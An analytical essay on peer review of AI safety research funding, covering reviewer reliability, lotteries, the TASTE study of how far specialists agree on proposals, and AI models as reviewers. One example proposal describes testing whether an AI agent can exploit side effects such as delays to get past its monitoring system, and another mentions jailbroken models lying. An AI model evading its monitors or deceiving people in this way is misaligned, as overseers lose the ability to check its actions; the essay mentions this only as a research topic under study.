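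Specialists may notice issues on which informed people disagree, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the funders chose who reviewed what. The gap was also small, at less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. An earlier study, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found that expertise made almost no difference to whether pairs of reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. They agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the weaker applications but only about a third of the best ones.

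In Norway, some reviewers' consistent harshness and others' consistent generosity explained only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Much more of it came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. A mismatch between reviewers' expertise and the applications would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary inconsistency.

A funder can reduce the role of luck by asking more people. If one review has reliability *r*, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, then the average of *k* reviews has reliability

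*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

At the Research Council of Norway, the reliability of a single review (*r*) was about 0.23, so averaging three reviews gives a reliability of 0.47. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 11 reviews.

Few alignment specialists are available for that much reviewing. In the first section's hypothetical funding round, 60 specialists shared 120 proposals and would have written six reviews each. With 11 reviews per proposal, each would have to write 22. The funder could add reviewers from other fields, but averaging only cancels errors that differ between reviewers. If most of the added reviewers share a mistaken objection, including them makes the average score more consistent but doesn't remove that error.

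### How criticism spreads through a panel

Kratsios argued that panels choose the least divisive ideas. One way this could happen is that criticism persuades reviewers more than praise does.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After reviewers scored a proposal, the researchers showed them a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers and let them change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

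The asymmetry is less certain than these averages suggest. A reviewer who gave the top score cannot see a higher one, so the fairest comparison uses only reviewers whose first score was in the middle. Among them, the simplest analysis gives a fall of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, a small difference. The gap widens again, to a fall of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51, when the researchers compare each reviewer's reactions to different proposals.

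The reviewers' explanations are consistent with this result. Those who had seen lower scores often went back to the proposal and found more weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they trusted their first judgement.

Seeing one another's scores would barely change the reviewers' average for the nonprofit in the first section. The four reviewers gave it 5, 6, 7 and 2 on NIH's scale, where lower is better. The alignment specialist, who gave the 2, would see only worse scores, and the fairness reviewer, who gave the 7, would see only better ones. The other two would see some of each and probably not change their scores. If the specialist and the fairness reviewer shifted by the average amounts Lane found, the scores would become 5, 6, 6.55 and 2.76, and the mean would go from 5 to about 5.1.

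The bigger danger is that the proposal's only supporter becomes less sure of it. A funder that offers golden tickets should therefore let reviewers use them before seeing anyone else's scores. The experiment also gave the specialist no chance to explain why the idea was good, which could help the proposal in a real meeting.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that funders who rank proposals by average score will tend to pass over novel ideas, because these are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave highly novel proposals lower scores but disagreed about them no more than about others, which weakens the case some people make for seeking out proposals that divide reviewers. If that finding is typical, many novel proposals will have no strong supporter on the panel, and golden tickets will get fewer of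 them funded than Kratsios hopes.

### Early grants and later track records

A panel's decision can also affect how later panels see an applicant. A 2018 study by Thijs Bol and colleagues compared applicants for early-career grants in the Netherlands who were just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups had almost the same review scores, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the narrow winners later received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers. The winners had more resources for further applications, and many of the losers stopped competing.

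Evidence from British medical research suggests that success in raising money is a poor guide to a scientist's later work. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that people who won an early grant later raised more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but their academic output was no different overall. Women who won grants, though, had more influence in their field afterwards than women who did not.

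The same process could put nonacademic safety organisations at a lasting disadvantage. A university group and a nonprofit might submit equally good proposals, and a panel might narrowly prefer the university group's. Three years later, the university group would have papers and a completed public grant, while the nonprofit may have neither. A reviewer would then be right to score the university group higher on track record, even though the first decision was close to random.

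### Drawing lots

If the choice between good proposals is partly luck, a funder could openly use a lottery. In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject proposals that are not good enough. The funder may then fund a few outstanding proposals without a draw, and picks the remaining winners at random.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to allocate its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Reviewers do not see the applicants' names and decide only whether an idea is workable and could transform its field. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed the scheme's applicants, and 126 replied, 39 percent of those invited. Of these, 63 percent found the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. Only 40 percent supported lotteries for other kinds of grant.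 Support was higher among applicants who had won funding.

Most of these applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposals, although supporters hope that lotteries will also save researchers' time. The survey could not show whether the winners produced better research than researchers chosen by a panel would have.

A lottery helps proposals that reviewers consider acceptable but not excellent. In the Horizon Europe competition described in the previous section, 34 proposals passed the quality threshold and the Commission funded ten of them. A conceptual alignment proposal with 12 points would have passed but not been funded. It would have had a 29 percent chance of funding if the Commission had drawn all ten winners at random from the 34, and a 17 percent chance if the Commission had funded the top five and drawn the other five from the remaining 29.

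A lottery would not help a proposal that reviewers reject at the first step. At the Alignment Project, at least 94 percent of rejections happened before the shortlist, so a draw among the 101 shortlisted proposals would have changed little for most applicants. A lottery also would not have helped anyone who failed NSF's validation requirement.

A lottery also makes no use of what specialists know. In the example explaining Larks's objection, a lottery for NSF's 20 grants would fund about six of the 30 strong proposals, no more than reviewers would if they couldn't tell strong proposals from the rest. Specialists should pick more of the strong ones. A lottery therefore makes most sense when a funder can't find specialists or suspects that its reviewers are biased against a type of proposal.

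Funders rarely emphasise that lotteries can also help them learn what their grants achieved. Because chance decides who wins, a funder can compare winners and losers years later. Publishing the names of applicants who lost only in the draw would also help those applicants, because the next panel would know that reviewers had judged their proposals good enough to fund.

### Which findings carry over to alignment

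The findings about money and luck should apply best to alignment. In any field, winning a grant gives a team time to write papers and further applications. Reviewers in many fields have low agreement, and it could be worse in alignment. In Norway, reviewers disagreed about 13 percent more in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences, although this comparison reflects how one funder ran its panels. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, which may make their reviews less consistent.

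Lane's result, to the extent that it is real, is likely to hold for AI safety proposals too, because criticism probably affects reviewers in much the same way whatever the subject. It is harder to tell whether the penalty for novelty would carry over, because Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty against a huge medical literature with standard keywords, which alignment does not have. Reviewers from established fields may well mark down alignment ideas that are unfamiliar to them, but alignment specialists may not find the same ideas novel.

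The finding that specialists judge better depends more on having an established field. Li and Franzoni's team could test it because medicine has many journals and enough researchers to make citations a useful measure. Similar measures might work for alignment research on today's models, such as a study of whether a monitor catches a cheating system. But citations of a conceptual argument about far more capable systems would mostly show whether other alignment researchers liked it. Specialists might still be the better judges of such arguments, but the medical studies can't establish that.

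Of the findings from the medical experiments, the leniency of outsiders is the least safe to assume for AI safety proposals. A machine learning researcher who reviews an alignment experiment is like the heart specialist, who has the right general training but lacks some details. But a control theorist who reviews a conceptual proposal may reject its whole method. The medical experiments do not cover that case, which is the one critics of public funders worry about most.

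A funder could test whether expertise changes the verdict by sending the same alignment proposals to reviewers from several fields. If scores varied about as much as in Boudreau's experiment, the funder would need around 80 proposals, each read by a different reviewer from each field, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference between two fields. That would take around 80 alignment specialists reading one proposal each, or somewhat more than 40 reading two each. The funder could use proposals it had already decided on, so the test wouldn't affect any applicant's grant.

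## Whether AI safety researchers agree on which proposals are good

The usual remedy for expertise mismatch is to have specialists judge proposals. The less those specialists agree about which proposals are good, the more an applicant's chances depend on which of them the funder asks. The best evidence so far on how much they agree comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), although its main aim was to test whether AI models could predict researchers' verdicts.

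### Ten judges and 135 proposals

The judges were ten researchers who run experiments on AI safety, with six months to four years of experience. Baig and colleagues recruited them through MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote all 135 proposals in the study, each roughly 280 words long. Baig and colleagues started from 93 earlier proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for Anthropic's fellowship, in which one or two people work on a project for four months. They had the model infer what question might have prompted each one, and added some questions of their own. For each of 45 questions, the model wrote 80 new proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by AI models, cut these to three.

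In one proposal, researchers would test whether an AI agent can use side effects such as delays to learn how to get past the system monitoring it. They would let a model attack the system with and without records of its earlier interactions, and compare how often it succeeded.

Four judges read each set of three proposals. They scored every proposal from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and reported how confident they were about the set. The judges then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and could revise their scores afterward. Baig and colleagues could therefore compare a judge's preference with those of two judges who had read the same proposals but hadn't joined that judge's discussion.

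### How 53 percent became 77 percent

Before discussion, judges from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise the figure, which was 49 percent afterwards. Medical reviewers had shown the same pattern in the NIH experiment, where discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

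Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a judge reported strong confidence after the discussion. It was 68 percent in those cases, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues considered every pair of proposals scored by the same judge, even if the two proposals answered different questions. They kept a pair only if the judge was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. If the ten judges shared the work equally, each scored 54 proposals, which makes 1,431 pairs per judge and about 14,300 in total. Only 166 pairs met the criteria. One proposal appeared in 40 of those, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, fewer than one in 100 of the original pairs.

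On these 92 pairs, the team estimates that other researchers agree with the judge's preference 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, nobody in the other group had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where the same person in the other group had scored both, agreement was 83 percent. When the team removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, agreement fell to about 70 percent.

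The 77 percent figure therefore overstates how often specialists would agree in an ordinary competition, where a funder can't set aside proposals that its reviewers feel unsure about or score almost the same. Proposals close to the funding line are often of this kind. The figure also largely measures how often other researchers agreed with three confident colleagues, who set the preferred answer for 79 of the 92 pairs. One of the three set it for 38, and four of the ten judges set none.

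Specialists may, however, agree more about real proposals than the 53 percent figure suggests. One AI model wrote all the proposals in the study and the team filtered them for quality, so they were probably more alike than the proposals a funder receives. Nearly three quarters of the scores were 2 or 3. Many of the 800 or so applications to the Alignment Project must have been weak in obvious ways, and specialists would probably agree about most of those, though they might still agree little about the best tenth.

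Some readers objected that the judges had too little time. The judges had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another hour to discuss them with a partner, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is long enough to read a 280-word proposal several times but not to look up earlier work or think through an experiment. In a separate exercise without discussion, reviewers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. They preferred each kind about half the time and agreed with one another only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that those reviewers had needed both more time and a discussion.

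So more careful reviewing might well raise agreement. But UK AISI allowed five working days for its first sift, which suggests that funders' specialists can be rushed too.

### Why the judges disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The judges had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings | 23% |
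| They gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One judge misread the proposal | 17% |
| One judge did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Better writing and more time for reviewers should prevent many of these. The two largest causes, different expectations and different priorities, account for 44 percent and are harder to remove because well-informed people can differ on both.

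In one discussion, a judge favoured a proposal to check directly whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model, because it was the simplest first step. The other judge thought this was too obvious and preferred a proposal that drew on research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After explaining their reasons, both kept their original rankings. A funder could settle part of such a dispute by stating in its call for proposals how much novelty matters, but it has no comparable way to settle whether a technique will work.

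The judges did share one preference, which was that they tended to favor proposals that AI models picked as more novel and less feasible. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each of the 92 pairs was more novel, and which one a two-person team was more likely to finish. The correlation between the judges' preferences and novelty was between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the model.

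This may be consistent with what Boudreau and colleagues found in medicine, where a little novelty raised scores and only the most novel proposals scored badly. The TASTE team had selected proposals partly for their similarity to existing human ones, which probably removed the strangest ideas before any judge saw them. We therefore still don't know how these specialists would treat a very unusual proposal.

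### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

If single reviewers are unreliable, a funder can ask several and go with the majority. Suppose three reviewers vote on which of two proposals is better, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 77 percent of the time, the majority is right about 87 percent of the time. If each is right only 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 57 percent of the time, and it would take roughly 120 such reviewers to reach 87 percent. In a field with few specialists, a funder can't make up for poor judgement by adding reviewers.

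This calculation needs to know how often reviewers are right, but TASTE measures only how often they agree. Two independent reviewers who are each right 62 percent of the time will agree on about 53 percent of pairs:

0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53.

Two reviewers who are each *wrong* 62 percent of the time will also agree about 53 percent of the time. The judges' low agreement could therefore reflect judgement that is fairly useful or judgement that is worse than chance. To find out which, someone would have to carry out the projects and compare the results, and even that might not be enough for research on systems far more capable than today's.

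The calculation also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, but specialists who read the same forums and trained in the same programmes may share a blind spot. Suppose a shared false assumption leads every reviewer to choose the worse proposal in 20 percent of pairs, and each reviewer is right about 96 percent of the time on the remaining pairs. Each is still right 77 percent of the time overall, but a majority of three reviewers would now be right in about 80 percent of pairs instead of 87, and adding a hundred more reviewers would not raise this above 80 percent. The reviewers would also agree with one another very often, so a funder that checked only their agreement would think the panel was excellent.

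A reviewer from a neighbouring field who doesn't share the false assumption could help here, even if they are less accurate on the other pairs. But one outsider among three reviewers would be outvoted unless the funder asked for reasons as well as votes.

### Which specialists?

TASTE provides little evidence about conceptual alignment research, because all ten judges were experimenters and the projects were supposed to produce measurable results within four months. The invented nonprofit's original plan, to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction, would not have been one of those projects.

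Specialists may well agree even less about a plan like that. Different expectations, including about how future AI systems will behave, were the largest source of disagreement in TASTE, and conceptual proposals depend on such expectations much more than experiments do. But so few people do conceptual work that many learned it from one another, which might make them agree closely. A funder could reasonably describe both TASTE's experimenters and the theory-minded team at UK AISI as alignment experts, yet the two groups could score the same conceptual proposal very differently.

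Admissions to the MATS fellowship give a little more evidence that specialists in different areas look for different things. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and mentors ranked the applicants who reached the last stage. According to *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to come from MATS, mentors in interpretability put a lot of weight on mathematics and relevant research skills, while mentors in AI control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The mentors were choosing people for different jobs, so this is only weak evidence that they would disagree about ideas.

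Some applicants also took a test of "research taste", in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, from the same set of analyses, reports that 47 percent of those in the top category were on a mentor's ranked list, compared with 12 percent of those in the bottom one. A randomly chosen ranked test-taker has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 percent of the time. So the test and the mentors' rankings seem to reflect some common standard, but only weakly. These figures are approximate at best, because the analysis gives the number of applicants at this stage as about 600 in one place and 791 in another.

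References had more influence. *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* notes that, of all reference types, those from AI safety organisations best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant. Applicants with such references may have more relevant experience, but we would also expect this result if insiders trusted other insiders, which is the danger that critics of the field's culture describe.

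Specialist reviewers' backgrounds could affect what they fund, and one critic argued that this has happened at philanthropic funders. The critic, who had run a donor-funded political advocacy group, estimated that the field's grantmaking teams had four people with a research background for every one with an advocacy background. The critic argued that such teams see the merits of research more easily and are often on friendly terms with the researchers who apply. In the critic's view, the field has therefore produced many good ideas for AI policy but employs few people to turn them into law. By the critic's count, three researchers worked on AI governance in the US for every advocate, and the critic thought there should instead be three advocates for every researcher.

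The critic has an obvious stake in the question, and the numbers don't show whether grantmaking teams resemble the field because they shaped it or because they hire from it. US tax law also restricts how private foundations can pay for lobbying, which would reduce funding for advocacy regardless of who made the decisions. Still, people who have spent their careers on research probably have some tendency to overvalue it.

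The critic also looked up the staff of five large funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. As a remedy, the critic proposed a written rubric with a set number of points for each criterion, like those the critic had used to award money for homelessness services.

TASTE suggests that a rubric alone would not make specialists agree. Its judges had a long one, with a description of every score and an example of a proposal that deserved a 5, yet they agreed little more than half the time before they talked. But the rubric did not set weights for importance, feasibility and novelty, and differences in how judges weighted them were the second-largest cause of disagreement. A rubric that set these weights might increase agreement. It would also let applicants see and challenge what a funder values, even if reviewers still disagreed about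 the scores.

### AI models as reviewers

Because specialists are scarce and AI models are cheap, funders will be tempted to use models as reviewers instead. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs of proposals. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the judge's preference 60 percent of the time, and the worst did so 41 percent of the time.

The best score, Fable 5's 60 percent, is not impressive, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would score that high. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. The nine tested models released after Fable 5, in June and July 2026, did no better. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came closest with 59 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent.

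However, comparing the models' 60 percent with the researchers' 77 percent is unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner before settling on their preferences, while each model worked alone. Researchers working alone had also barely agreed with one another, though on a much less selective set of pairs. The result shows that models do worse than researchers who have discussed a proposal with a partner.

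The models' mistakes also matter more to a funder than their average score does. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the team showed them the same two proposals in the opposite order. Many gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. A funder that used such a model might reward applicants for repeating the wording of its call.

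A model can disagree with specialists and still be right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored models on results instead of opinions. It gave models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research and asked them to choose the experiments, which a separate AI system then ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time that the best human attempts had taken to reach the same scores. This result is very different from TASTE's, though the margin is uncertain, with a plausible range from slightly faster than the humans to more than four times as fast.

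The main difference is probably the kind of judgement involved. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problem in advance and told the models how well each experiment had worked before they chose the next. A grant reviewer has to decide whether a problem is worth working on, usually without that feedback. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar difference in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

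A model could have more modest uses, such as checking whether a reviewer has misread a proposal or missed earlier work. These two problems together caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE. A model could also screen out the weakest applications. In the MATS admissions, an AI system advised research groups on which applicants to consider. Mentors almost never ranked applicants it advised against, while only about 3 percent of its favourable recommendations led to a ranking. However, an AI screen had removed some applicants before any mentor could consider them, so the system's rejections may look more accurate than they were. A funder that tried this on proposals should have specialists read a random sample of those the model rejects, since it could easily reject an odd but brilliant idea.
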